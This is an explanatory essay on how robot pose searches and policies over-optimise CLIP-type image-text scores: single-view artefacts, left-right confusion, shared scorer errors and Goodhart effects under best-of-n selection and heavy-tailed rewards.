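# Over-optimising against a learned image-text scorer: why arrangements that score well from one camera view fail from others

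## How a picture-and-text model becomes something to optimise

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. One common kind scores how well a picture matches a sentence, and a computer can then search for the picture with the highest score. Roboticists use this to turn instructions into goals. They write a sentence, have a program try arrangements of a simulated scene, and keep the one whose picture scores highest. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) did this with a simulated humanoid figure and a blue cube in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*. For the instruction "holding a blue box", the highest-scoring pose looks right from the front, where the figure and cube appear close together, but the side views show that they are far apart.

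People accept this risk because describing a task in one sentence takes almost no effort, while the alternatives are difficult or expensive. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to supply the reward. For a humanoid that must stand up, a formula based on the height of its centre of mass will do, but the simulator has no such formula for sitting in the lotus position. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that writing rewards by hand is often infeasible and that learning them from human feedback is expensive.

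In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) still describe a choice between having people label robot episodes by hand and using brittle formulas that engineers tune by trial and error. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot episodes, and no model did well across all the tasks. These models give a whole video a progress mark from 1 to 5, rather than matching one picture to one sentence. In simulation, the accuracy of a reward model correlated strongly with the success of the robot that learned from it (r = 0.83).

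### The scorer

The best-known picture-and-sentence matcher is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million captioned images collected from the web. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is an embedding, which one can think of as an arrow in a space with many dimensions.

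A batch of N captioned images has N² possible image-caption pairs, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of real pairs point in similar directions and those of wrong pairs do not. The method is called "contrastive" because it contrasts real pairs with wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gave 32,768 real pairs and more than a billion wrong ones. They had first tried to predict captions word by word, and found that learning was much more efficient when the model only had to predict which caption belonged to which image.

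The easier task also requires the model to learn less. It has to score a caption about a dog on a sofa above 32,767 others, most of which mention neither dogs nor sofas, so the right nouns will usually be enough. Cachet and colleagues cite a similar argument, that such models handle word order badly because contrastive training does little to reward learning it.

The measure of agreement between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

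$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the image and text vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *Is CLIP ideal?* that a high value should indicate that picture and text match in meaning, and a low one that they are unrelated. The value is not a percentage of correctness. When Cachet and colleagues scored internet photographs of people in the tree yoga pose against an accurate description, every photograph scored below 0.62. A search therefore relies on the ranking, and small differences near the top decide which arrangement the search selects. A model used this way is called a scorer, and the cosine similarity it computes for an image and a text is called the image-text score.

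### From an arrangement to a number

A scorer rates pictures, whereas a robot has to arrange objects. Cachet and colleagues spell out the steps in between. The first ingredient is a configuration, written q: the positions, orientations and joint angles that determine what the scene looks like. In the humanoid scene q consists of 31 numbers, which cover the torso, the joints and the place and tilt of the cube. Speeds play no part, since a still image does not show them. A rendering function then draws the configuration as one camera would see it, and the resulting image is a view. The image encoder embeds the view, the text encoder embeds the instruction x, and because both embeddings have length 1 the cosine similarity reduces to a dot product:

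$$S_{\text{single}}(q,x) = f_{\text{image}}\big(f_{\text{render}}(q)\big) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(x)$$

This is the single-view score. The search looks for the configuration that makes it as large as possible:

$$q^{*} \in \arg\max_{q \in Q^{a}} S_{\text{single}}(q,x)$$

Here Qᵃ is the set of admissible configurations, such as those in which no object passes through another. The formula contains very little other physics. It doesn't require the figure to keep its balance or the cube to be within reach, so these things can affect the result only if they show up in the picture.

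With m cameras, and so m rendering functions, the multi-view score is the average:

$$S_{\text{multi}}(q,x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_{\text{image}}\big(f_k(q)\big) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(x)$$

The text embedding is the same in every term, so a program can average the image embeddings first and multiply by the text embedding once. It can store one averaged embedding per configuration and compare it with any new sentence later. Averaging also lets a strong view make up for a weak one. Scores of 0.66, 0.57 and 0.57 have the same average as three scores of 0.60. The multi-view score therefore discourages but does not rule out a pose that looks right from only one side.

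### Three ways to search

The mildest way to optimise a score is to generate many candidates and keep the best. *Dream2Real* (Kapelyukh, Ren and colleagues, 2023) does this with a real robot arm. The robot scans a table, builds a 3D model of what is on it, and virtually moves one object to each point of a dense grid. It discards positions where the object would collide with something or hang in mid-air, renders the others from one fixed camera, and scores the images with CLIP. On five tabletop tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl, the top-scoring position was correct 83% of the time, against 17% for a random physically possible position, so the scores carry real information. The system divides each score by the score for a neutral caption such as "an apple and a bowl", so that the spatial relation counts for more than the presence of the objects. Without that step, success fell to 40%.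 In the humanoid study, the candidates were 2.5 million stored poses.

Gradient ascent can reach values of q that are not on the list of candidates. It works out which small change to q would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats. But the slope of a CLIP-type score is a poor guide. Cachet and colleagues counted at least seven separate peaks in the score as the humanoid's joints turned by less than one degree. They therefore trained a small network to imitate the averaged image embeddings, which gave a smoother score to climb. This score approximates the original scorer, which itself approximates human judgement. They took 80 steps from each of 256 promising poses, and after every step a physics engine pushed apart any overlapping objects.

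Training a policy usually puts the most optimisation pressure on the score. A policy is a function that chooses an agent's actions from what the agent observes, and here the image-text score is the reward for those actions. Over many updates, the policy shifts towards whatever actions raise the score, including ones nobody would have thought to list. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid this way from sentences like "a humanoid robot kneeling", but left the question of how robust CLIP rewards are to this pressure for future work.

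This order is a rule of thumb. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning on language models. It used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to track how far each method moved the model's outputs from their starting point. Selection stays close to the start, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. But Gao and colleagues warn against treating this distance as an amount of optimisation, because a policy can move far without changing its score, or gain a lot from a small, well-aimed change. A search through millions of poses may well optimise the score more strongly than a short training run.

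### What a high score can hide

The image-text score is a proxy objective, a quantity that a computer can measure and maximise. The true objective is the outcome people want, here a figure holding a box. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height is a useful sign of ability, but a coach who considers nothing else will choose some tall people who play badly. Over-optimisation occurs when further gains on the proxy come from its errors, and the true objective stalls or falls.

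With the blue box, the scorer may have read the picture correctly. The front view does not show how far away the cube is, and Cachet and colleagues remark that the distance would be ambiguous even for a human with only that view. This is missing evidence, meaning a fact about the scene that the view does not show. If two configurations produce the same image, the single-view formula gives them the same score for every sentence, so no scorer can separate them without another view, such as one from a second camera.

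Misjudged evidence is a fact that the view shows but the scorer gets wrong. Cachet and colleagues moved the humanoid gradually from a pose with one hand raised to a pose with the other raised, and scored each image against a sentence for the left hand and a sentence for the right. The images clearly showed which hand was up, but the two scores rose and fell together, as they also did on real-world video. The fault lay in the text encoder, which gave the two sentences embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9978. With unit vectors that close, the two scores for any image can differ by at most about 0.07, and in these tests they were almost the same. This is a shared error, meaning one that the scorer repeats in every view. Averaging over views does not remove it, because every camera's image is compared with the same text embeddings.

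CLIP also struggles with spatial relations other than left and right. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) altered captions of real photographs one detail at a time. Changing a spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath", barely moved CLIP's text embedding (the average similarity between old and new was 0.992), while changing a colour moved it further (0.943). After a spatial change, the photograph matched the true caption better than the false one in only 34% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance. A simple classifier can still identify the relation almost perfectly from the text encoder's activity at the relation word, but the information is lost when the encoder compresses the whole caption into a single vector. Part of the loss is due to length, since most of the captions were five sentences long. With one sentence, CLIP kept 52% of the spatial signal that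 a plain word count provides, compared with 98% for colour.

Kang and colleagues trace the weakness to the geometry of the embedding space. They offer a proof that no space of this type can represent basic image content correctly and also handle any one of spatial relations, negation, or which object has which colour. The proof starts from a picture of two objects, such as a cup and a table. The picture's embedding has to be a blend of "cup" and "table" to lie close to both and far from everything else, and a blend does not record which object is on top. But that step requires the best possible separation, when a correct ranking would be enough. The proof is therefore probably better evidence of what training tends to produce in these models than of a limit on all of them.

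Extra cameras can sometimes help when the scorer misjudges evidence, too. In two tasks in the humanoid study, the scorer treated the horizon as something to sit or lie on, so it gave higher scores to a figure floating in the air. All three cameras were at the same height, and Cachet and colleagues suggest adding views from other heights. Kapelyukh and colleagues also propose scoring from several views, and report that a request for "a fork to the left of a knife" often puts the knife on the left. More cameras are unlikely to fix that error, because the right and wrong captions contain the same words, and a camera on the far side of the table would see left and right swapped.

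## Choosing the best of 2.5 million poses from one view or three

The blue-box pose comes from an experiment in which Cachet and colleagues searched the same list of poses twice, once with one camera and once with three. They took the humanoid from OpenAI's Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments, gave it feet so that it could stand, and added a blue cube with 15 cm sides. ChatGPT wrote descriptions of what the figure might be doing. After removing duplicates and correcting about a tenth of the texts by hand, the researchers had 256 tasks, from "standing up" to "in a Bruce Lee fighting stance". The cube is part of 36 tasks and has no role in 188. The researchers did not filter the tasks to favour those on which their method did well.

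The search can only find poses that are already on its list, so the list needs variety. The researchers built three lists of 2.5 million poses each. For one they let the figure move at random, and for another they drew each of the 31 numbers at random. They started the third with 500,000 random-movement poses. They then took 256,000 poses at a time, used gradient descent to push apart the ones that the scorer embedded most alike, and added the results to the list, repeating this until it was full. The best front-view score for each task averaged 0.6260 with the third list, against 0.6132 and 0.6128 with the others, so they used the third list for the rest of the study.

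The scorer was EVA02-E-14+, a CLIP-type model roughly ten times the size of those in earlier work on image-text rewards. The one-view search used a single camera facing the figure from 2.65 metres away. The three-view search added cameras 45 degrees to the left and right and kept the pose with the highest average score. The researchers then scored both sets of winners from five directions, including two held-out views, at 22.5 degrees to either side, that neither search had used. The table gives the average scores over the 256 tasks.

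| Poses chosen from | Left (45°) | Mid-left (22.5°, held out) | Front (0°) | Mid-right (22.5°, held out) | Right (45°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front view only | 0.5835 | 0.6050 | 0.6260 | 0.6030 | 0.5786 |
| Three views | 0.6104 | 0.6138 | 0.6147 | 0.6143 | 0.6123 |

The one-view picks score 0.0425 lower from the left than from the front, while the three-view picks score 0.0043 lower. The drop of 0.0425 is more than three times the gain from the better list of poses. The three-view picks are more consistent, but their front-view score is 0.0113 lower than that of the one-view picks.

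The held-out views are a fairly gentle test because each camera stood halfway between two of the cameras used in the three-view search, at the same height. No camera looked from above, from behind or straight from the side. A bigger limitation is that success is measured only by a scorer. The simulator has the exact distance between the cube and the figure's hands, but the study does not use it to check whether the figure is holding anything, and no panel of people rated the poses.

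### What the front camera misses

Cachet and colleagues show six tasks in which a high front-view score is misleading, for three reasons. In the downward-facing dog, a yoga pose with hands and feet on the floor and hips in the air, the body hides the right leg from the front camera. "Box step-up" fails in the same way as the blue box, because the cube is farther from the figure than it looks. In the warrior yoga pose and the boxing guard, the figure looks right from the front, but the side views show that it could not keep its balance.

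Turning the camera by 45 degrees is enough to supply the evidence missing from the front view. If the cube moves a distance d directly away from the front camera, it looks slightly smaller but stays in the same part of the picture. Seen from a camera turned by an angle θ, the cube also shifts sideways by about d sin θ, which is 0.38d at 22.5 degrees and 0.71d at 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, a cube one metre too far back therefore appears about 70 cm to one side of where it should be.

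Balance also improves, which is more surprising because the score contains no term for it. Cachet and colleagues write that stability "emerges" from optimising the multi-view score. This is probably because people photographed in a boxing guard are not falling over, so a figure that visibly leans matches the text less well. A lean towards the front camera is hard to see from the front alone. Their evidence for better balance is a handful of pictures, though, and they don't count how many poses stay upright when the simulation runs. We also can't tell from six chosen examples how common each problem is among the 256 tasks.

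### Which gains other scorers confirm

Four other CLIP-type scorers also scored the same poses. EVA02-E-14 is closely related to the scorer that selected the poses and was trained on the same collection of captioned images. The other three were trained on different collections (DFN, MetaCLIP and DataComp). The next table shows the three-view picks' average score minus the one-view picks' average, so a positive number means the three-view picks scored higher.

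| Scorer | Front | Mid-right (held out) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-E-14+ (chose the poses) | −0.0113 | +0.0113 | +0.0269 | +0.0337 |
| EVA02-E-14 | −0.0054 | +0.0115 | +0.0222 | +0.0303 |
| ViT-H-14 (DFN) | −0.0010 | +0.0076 | +0.0183 | +0.0230 |
| ViT-H-14 (MetaCLIP) | −0.0003 | +0.0081 | +0.0151 | +0.0139 |
| ViT-bigG-14 (DataComp) | −0.0002 | +0.0095 | +0.0168 | +0.0200 |

The scorers use different scales, so a gap of 0.01 need not mean the same thing in two rows. From the front, the one-view picks average 0.6260 under the selecting scorer and 0.2771 under the DataComp one. Under the selecting scorer (top row), the one-view picks happen to lead from the front and trail from the mid-right by the same amount, 0.0113. If the other scorers merely had smaller scales, both gaps should shrink by about the same factor, but under the three less related scorers the front-view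 lead almost vanishes (0.0002 to 0.0010), while the mid-right deficit stays between 0.0076 and 0.0095.

So most of the extra front-view score from the one-view search seems to appear only with the scorer used in that search and, to some extent, with its close relative. Misjudged evidence would produce this pattern. Each scorer has its own errors that make it overrate some images, and a search through millions of images tends to pick those out, as the next section explains.

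The losses from the side, by contrast, appear under every scorer. If the cube is a metre out of reach, any reasonable scorer can detect that once the camera moves to where the gap is visible. Switching scorers without moving the camera would not have exposed the problem, because from the front all four of the other scorers still rate the one-view picks at least as highly as the three-view ones.

This reading is uncertain for three reasons. The tables have no error bars, and a gap of 0.0002 may well be zero. All five scorers are CLIP-type models, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. The three-view search also averages three scores for each pose, so an error in one score counts for less even if the extra cameras show nothing new. The study did not test three cameras placed a few degrees apart, which would have separated the effect of averaging from the benefit of seeing the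 sides.

### Climbing beyond the list

After retrieving the best poses, Cachet and colleagues tried to improve them by gradient ascent on a distilled model, the small network that approximates the scorer's averaged image embeddings. It has about 5 million parameters and processes 256 poses in half a millisecond, compared with 21 seconds for the original scorer. Its scores were typically off by 0.009, slightly more than the rapid wobbles in the original score.

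The search did not find poses that only the copy rated highly, which would have been a sign of over-optimisation. The researchers tracked the copy's score and the exact score together, and both levelled off after about 60 steps, with no fall in the exact score. But this check only compares the copy with the scorer it imitates. If the scorer overrates a pose and the copy has learned the same error, both scores will rise together.

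The gains were modest. With three views, the average score rose from 0.6265 to 0.6289 when the winner among the 256 improved poses was chosen with the copy, and to 0.6343 when it was chosen with the original scorer. (These multi-view scores run slightly higher than a plain average of the single-view scores, so they are not comparable with the tables above.) The gain from the first step again carried over to the other scorers more fully than the gain from the second. Improving the poses against the copy and choosing with it added 0.0024 under the original scorer and between 0.0017 and 0.0037 under the other four. Choosing with the original scorer instead added another 0.0054 under that scorer and 0.0036 under its relative, but only 0.0005 to 0.0012 under the remaining three.

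A plausible explanation is that the copy is too smooth to reproduce the original's irregularities, so gradient ascent cannot exploit them, whereas choosing the final pose with the original scorer can. Cachet and colleagues say that the improved poses sometimes look more convincing to a human viewer and hardly ever less so, though this is their impression, not the result of a rating study.

### Errors that all three cameras share

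Some of the chosen poses were still wrong. Cachet and colleagues trained a policy to reach the chosen poses, then examined the ten tasks in which its score fell furthest below that of the goal pose. Two of these tasks, "sitting cross-legged on the floor, hands resting on the knees" and one about lying on the stomach, failed because of the horizon. The cameras were all at the same height, so the horizon crossed the figure at the same level in every picture, and a floating figure with its legs along that line looked seated from all three directions. The policy tried to reach this position by jumping, but could not jump accurately enough to line its legs up with the horizon.

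The simulator also drew shadows, so the pictures may have contained a clue that the figure was off the ground. If they did, the horizon failure is partly due to the scorer misjudging that clue, and a camera at another height would help by making this error less likely.

The cube also affected which poses scored best in tasks that do not mention it. For a weightlifter and an archer, it seemed to count as a kettlebell and a quiver, and the goal poses required the figure to handle it with great skill. In three other tasks, including the plank, the cube lowered the score just by being visible, so the highest-scoring poses had it out of shot. The goal pose for the plank scored 0.679, while the policy reached roughly the same plank with the cube in view and scored about 0.63. That difference is larger than the average loss when a pose chosen from one view is scored from the left, although a human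 judge would consider the cube irrelevant to the quality of a plank.

Kapelyukh and colleagues had already found a simple remedy for this in Dream2Real, their robot-arm system. It uses a language model to work out which objects matter for the instruction, and hides the rest before CLIP scores the image. In their cluttered tabletop scene, success fell from 83% to 17% when they left the other objects visible, no better than picking a physically possible position at random.

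Rapid wobbles in the score are harder to remove. The seven peaks within less than one degree of joint movement mean that two poses no person could tell apart may get noticeably different scores. *The Bare Necessities* (2024), a study of how to label objects in scanned rooms, found that CLIP's label for a real object can also change between almost identical viewpoints. One monitor was labelled a "power strip" from one angle and a "paper cutter" from another.

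That study concludes that averaging may not be the best way to combine views, and recommends using the view that best represents the object. This makes sense for labelling an existing object but not for choosing a pose, because a search that scored each pose only by its best view would again find poses that look right from one side. Kapelyukh and colleagues instead tried smoothing scores over neighbouring positions, so that an isolated high score counts for less. This made little difference. On the tabletop, 29 of 35 placements were correct with smoothing and 30 without it. In a scene with pool balls, 9 of 10 were correct with smoothing and 8 without it.

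The three-view ranking also differs from people's preferences near the top. Cachet and colleagues looked at the 21 highest-scoring configurations for the tree pose, in which a person stands on one leg. The top one scored clearly higher than another that, they say, people often prefer. They don't report how many people they asked. The 21 poses were quite varied, and they suggest, among other things, letting a user pick from such a shortlist.

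### Left, right and word order

Adding cameras cannot fix the confusion between a raised left hand and a raised right hand, because the scorer embeds the sentences describing them almost identically (cosine similarity 0.9978). The problem persists across several generations of CLIP-type models. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten of them, including models trained on LAION-2B, DataComp, MetaCLIP and DFN. The text embeddings for "left" and "right" had similarities between 0.972 and 0.996. In one test, each model had to rank a photograph of two objects against its mirror image, given a caption saying which object is on the left. After correction for a general preference for unmirrored photographs, accuracy was between 47% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

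The missing information turned out to be in the image embeddings. If z(I) is the embedding of a photograph and z(FI) that of its mirror image, then

$$z^{-}(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

keeps only what changes when the picture is flipped. A simple classifier trained on z⁻ could tell which side an object was on 77% to 99% of the time. The captions cannot use this, because the difference between a "left" caption and a "right" caption points almost at right angles to the direction in which the images differ. Rewording the caption rarely helps. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions and found none that worked for nine of the ten models. For the tenth, the best pair reached about 68%.

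This supports Cachet and colleagues' view that the fault lies on the text side, but only for clean photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background and swapped their places. The image embedding still recorded that the objects were side by side rather than one above the other, but in nine of the ten models it no longer recorded which object was on the left. The models lose this information when they condense a grid of features, one for each patch of the image, into a single vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou went back to the grid and compared where each named object appears, which raised left-right accuracy on a collection of 118,287 photographs from 51–53% to 81–96%.

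Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's repair uses the viewer's left and right. In the humanoid tasks, "left hand" means the figure's own left hand, which is on the right of the picture when the figure faces the camera. They leave such object-centred directions as an open problem, so their method might not fix the raised-hand example.

CLIP-type models are weak on word order more generally. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews the evidence, including Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in different orders and each fits a different picture. CLIP-type models score only slightly above chance on it. Garg and Shani tested the text encoder alone by swapping the two objects in short captions, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A classifier trained on CLIP's text embeddings told original captions from swapped ones 57% of the time. Even that may overstate how much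 the embeddings encode about word order, since the original captions usually describe the more plausible scene.

It is less clear whether more training can fix this. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on natural images, in some cases with a true spatial relation in every caption, and average left-right accuracy was 50.04%. They suggest that contrastive training does little to separate words that appear in nearly identical contexts. However, *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports that small models learn left and right from artificial one-dimensional images containing one or two objects, and apply the distinction to unseen pairs of objects. Contrastive training can evidently teach the distinction in simple settings like this.

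A fine-tuned CLIP in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) improved by 21.9% on ARO-Order, which tests sensitivity to the order of words in a caption. I don't think this shows that the raised-hand problem is solved, since a model can often reject a scrambled sentence without looking at the picture.

### Checking the placement instead of the score

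Dream2Real appeared some months before the humanoid study and judged success more directly. Kapelyukh and colleagues marked out the region where the object should end up, and counted a placement as correct if it fell inside. The full system's success rate on the tabletop tasks was 83%, against 54% for a "one-view" version. This comparison doesn't test multi-view scoring, because both versions scored the arrangements from a single fixed camera. The full system used its many views to build its 3D model and identify the objects. On a shelf scene, the one-view version often failed because it had misidentified an object. Kapelyukh and colleagues left multi-view scoring to future work.

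A robot planner's success can depend heavily on its scorer. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that predicts how the scene would unfold for each candidate movement, then carries out the movement whose predicted video best matches the instruction. In one test, on 288 simulated tasks, Li and colleagues gave the planner the true future video for each of twelve candidate movements, so that only the scorer could go wrong. The planner completed 93% of the tasks with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent video-language model, and none with a CLIP-style video encoder. A scorer has far fewer chances to rate a bad candidate highly among twelve than among 2.5 million, so the 93% is weak evidence of how the newer model would perform in a search as large as the humanoid one.

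In *Text-Guided 6D Object Pose Rearrangement via Closed-Loop VLM Agents*, Baik, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced similarity ranking with a generative vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. They show the model several views of a scene and ask whether the arrangement satisfies the instruction. If it doesn't, the model picks the most informative view and proposes a correction, and the loop repeats. They use several views because of depth ambiguity and occlusion, the same two problems Cachet and colleagues found. They also draw coordinate axes on the object, because left in the front view is right in the back view.

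With GPT-5.2 as the model, this method positioned objects correctly in 94.4% of position tasks and rotated them correctly in 56.6% of rotation tasks, compared with 93.7% and 31.3% for the best earlier system. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the contribution of the extra views. But judging the views together avoids one weakness of averaging, because a single view that shows the cube out of reach can be enough to reject a pose that looks good from the front.

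## Why selecting the top score selects errors

A search can return the wrong arrangement even if the scorer reads every picture correctly, because many configurations produce nearly the same picture. Take a simple camera with focal length f that looks along the z axis. A point at position (X, Y, Z) appears in the picture at

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad y = \frac{fY}{Z}$$

Doubling a point's camera coordinates X, Y and Z doesn't change its image coordinates x and y, so all points on a straight line through the camera land on the same spot in the image. A 15 cm cube 2.65 metres away and a 30 cm cube twice as far away fill the same part of the picture. In the humanoid scene of Cachet and colleagues, the cube has a fixed size, so moving it back one metre shrinks its image by about 27%. But the text "holding a blue box" fits boxes of any size, so the smaller image matches it about as well.

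If the torso hides a leg, small turns of the knee don't change the image. The slope of the exact score with respect to that joint is then zero, so gradient ascent leaves the knee where it started. In a search through a list, poses that differ only in the hidden leg get the same score.

When poses tie or nearly tie, the top-scoring one is likely to be of the most common kind. Suppose the cube looks held anywhere along a two-metre stretch of the front camera's line of sight, but the figure can actually touch it along only 10 cm. If the listed poses are spaced evenly along the two metres, 95% of those that look right are wrong, and the scores do not favour the other 5%. A physical rule, such as Dream2Real's ban on objects in mid-air, can remove some of these false matches without another camera.

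A second camera narrows the choice because the cube must also lie on the right line of sight from that camera, and the two lines cross at only one point. However, the search receives only a score, which reduces 31 numbers to one, so two visibly different pictures can get the same score.

### How much of a high score is luck

Scorers also make errors about what a picture does show. A simple model covers both problems by writing the score from view v as true quality plus an error:

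$$S_v = T + E_v$$

Here T is how well the configuration really fits the text, and E_v contains everything that makes the score from view v differ from it. Suppose that T and E_v are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with mean zero. Gao and colleagues derive what a score then implies about true quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S_v = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E_v)}$$

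If quality and error vary equally, a configuration that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A high score usually requires both good quality and an error that raises the score, so selecting for the score selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional variant and say that it affects every inexact measure.

The next step is to find the expected quality of the winner among n candidates. Let aₙ be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. The expected winning score is aₙ times the standard deviation of the scores, and substituting it into the formula above gives

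$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] = a_n\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E_v)}}$$

If both variances are 1 and n is 2.5 million (the size of the pose list in the humanoid study), the usual large-n approximation gives aₙ ≈ 5.05. A perfect scorer would find a pose of quality 5.05. A single camera gives a winning score of 5.05 × √2 = 7.14, of which 3.57 is quality and 3.57 is error.

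Halving every score would make the prediction accurate on average but leave the ranking unchanged, so the search would still choose the same pose, with a quality of 3.57 instead of 5.05. Improving the choice requires new information about the candidates.

The humanoid list doesn't quite fit these assumptions, because Cachet and colleagues chose its poses for variety instead of drawing them independently. The exact value of n matters little, though, since aₙ grows roughly as the square root of log n. A list of 2,500 independent poses would have an expected maximum of about 3.5.

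### What extra cameras can remove

Adding cameras helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose the errors from any two views have a correlation of ρ. One can then split each error into a part C, which is the same in every view and has variance ρ, and a part D_v, which is specific to the view and has variance 1 − ρ. Averaging over m views leaves C untouched and divides the variance of the specific part by m:

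$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v=1}^{m}E_v\right)=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

The table continues the illustration with ρ = 0.3. The held-out score is the winner's expected score from a camera that the search did not use.

| Cameras in the search | Winning score | Held-out score | True quality | Shared error in the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.14 | 4.64 | 3.57 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 5.30 | 4.08 | 1.22 |
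| Endlessly many | 5.76 | 5.76 | 4.43 | 1.33 |
| Perfect scorer | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 0 |

Going from one camera to three raises the winner's true quality by 0.51, about 60% of the most that extra cameras could add. With unlimited cameras, the winner would still be 0.62 short of what a perfect scorer would find. This gap is entirely due to shared error, because (1 − ρ)/m goes to zero as m grows, while ρ remains.

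A held-out view does not reveal this gap, because its score contains the same shared error as the others. Its score therefore overstates true quality by the amount in the last column. That amount grows as cameras are added, because the search has less view-specific error to select and selects more shared error instead. With infinitely many cameras, the winning and held-out scores are equal, and both are 1.33 too high. Agreement between cameras is therefore good evidence that a pose does not depend on one angle, but much weaker evidence that it fits the text.

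The benefit of extra cameras depends heavily on ρ. Three cameras would raise true quality from 3.57 to 4.37 if their errors were entirely separate, but only to 3.63 if ρ were 0.9. The humanoid study has no independent measure of quality, so its results can't be used to determine ρ.

A single value of ρ is also too simple, because cameras close together probably share more errors than cameras far apart. In the illustration, three-camera picks lose almost a point when scored from a held-out view, but in the humanoid study such picks scored about as well from the two in-between cameras as from the three used in the search.

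### How far the search moves

Best-of-n selection shifts the distribution of results towards high scores, and KL divergence measures the size of this shift. For an optimised distribution P and a starting distribution Q,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. To find its value for best-of-n, replace each score by its quantile u, the fraction of candidates that score lower. A random candidate has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

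$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 2.5 million this is about 13.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n draws rarely include the same result twice. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

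The figure of 13.7 nats for the humanoid search applies to 2.5 million fresh draws from a continuous range of poses, but the study used a fixed list. Always choosing one particular pose from that list has a divergence of log n, or 14.7 nats, relative to choosing at random.

The divergence also limits how much true quality can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a bound for candidates whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a selection method has a divergence of at most K and learns about quality from M pairwise comparisons, its expected gain is at most

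$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all candidates that are relevant to a given request. With K = 13.7 and σ = 1, the first term allows a gain of 5.24, just above the 5.05 of a perfect scorer. The second term means that extra search stops paying off when the comparisons contain too little information to guide it.

The second term does not apply directly to CLIP-type scorers, which learn from captioned images instead of comparisons between poses. The proof also assumes that comparisons give no information about candidates that were not compared, but a scorer trained on web photographs has to generalise to rendered poses. Still, a longer list of candidates probably can't make up for a distinction that the scorer never learned.

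### When more search makes the result worse

In the normal model, a larger search never lowers the winner's expected quality. With one camera, that quality rises from about 2.5 with 2,500 candidates to 3.57 with 2.5 million, even as the winning score becomes more inflated. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions, true reward would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments it eventually fell, so at least one assumption must have failed.

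El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the goal and the measure is very large (the tail of the gap's distribution).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If such an error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then under some technical regularity conditions, the expected quality of candidates that meet the required score falls back to the starting average as that score rises. This happens because one enormous error is more likely than good quality combined with a fairly large error, so the search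 finds otherwise ordinary candidates with enormous errors.

A limit on KL divergence does not solve this when the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy can add about 1 to its average reward by earning a reward of one million once in a million attempts, which barely changes its usual behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such a reward, a policy can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

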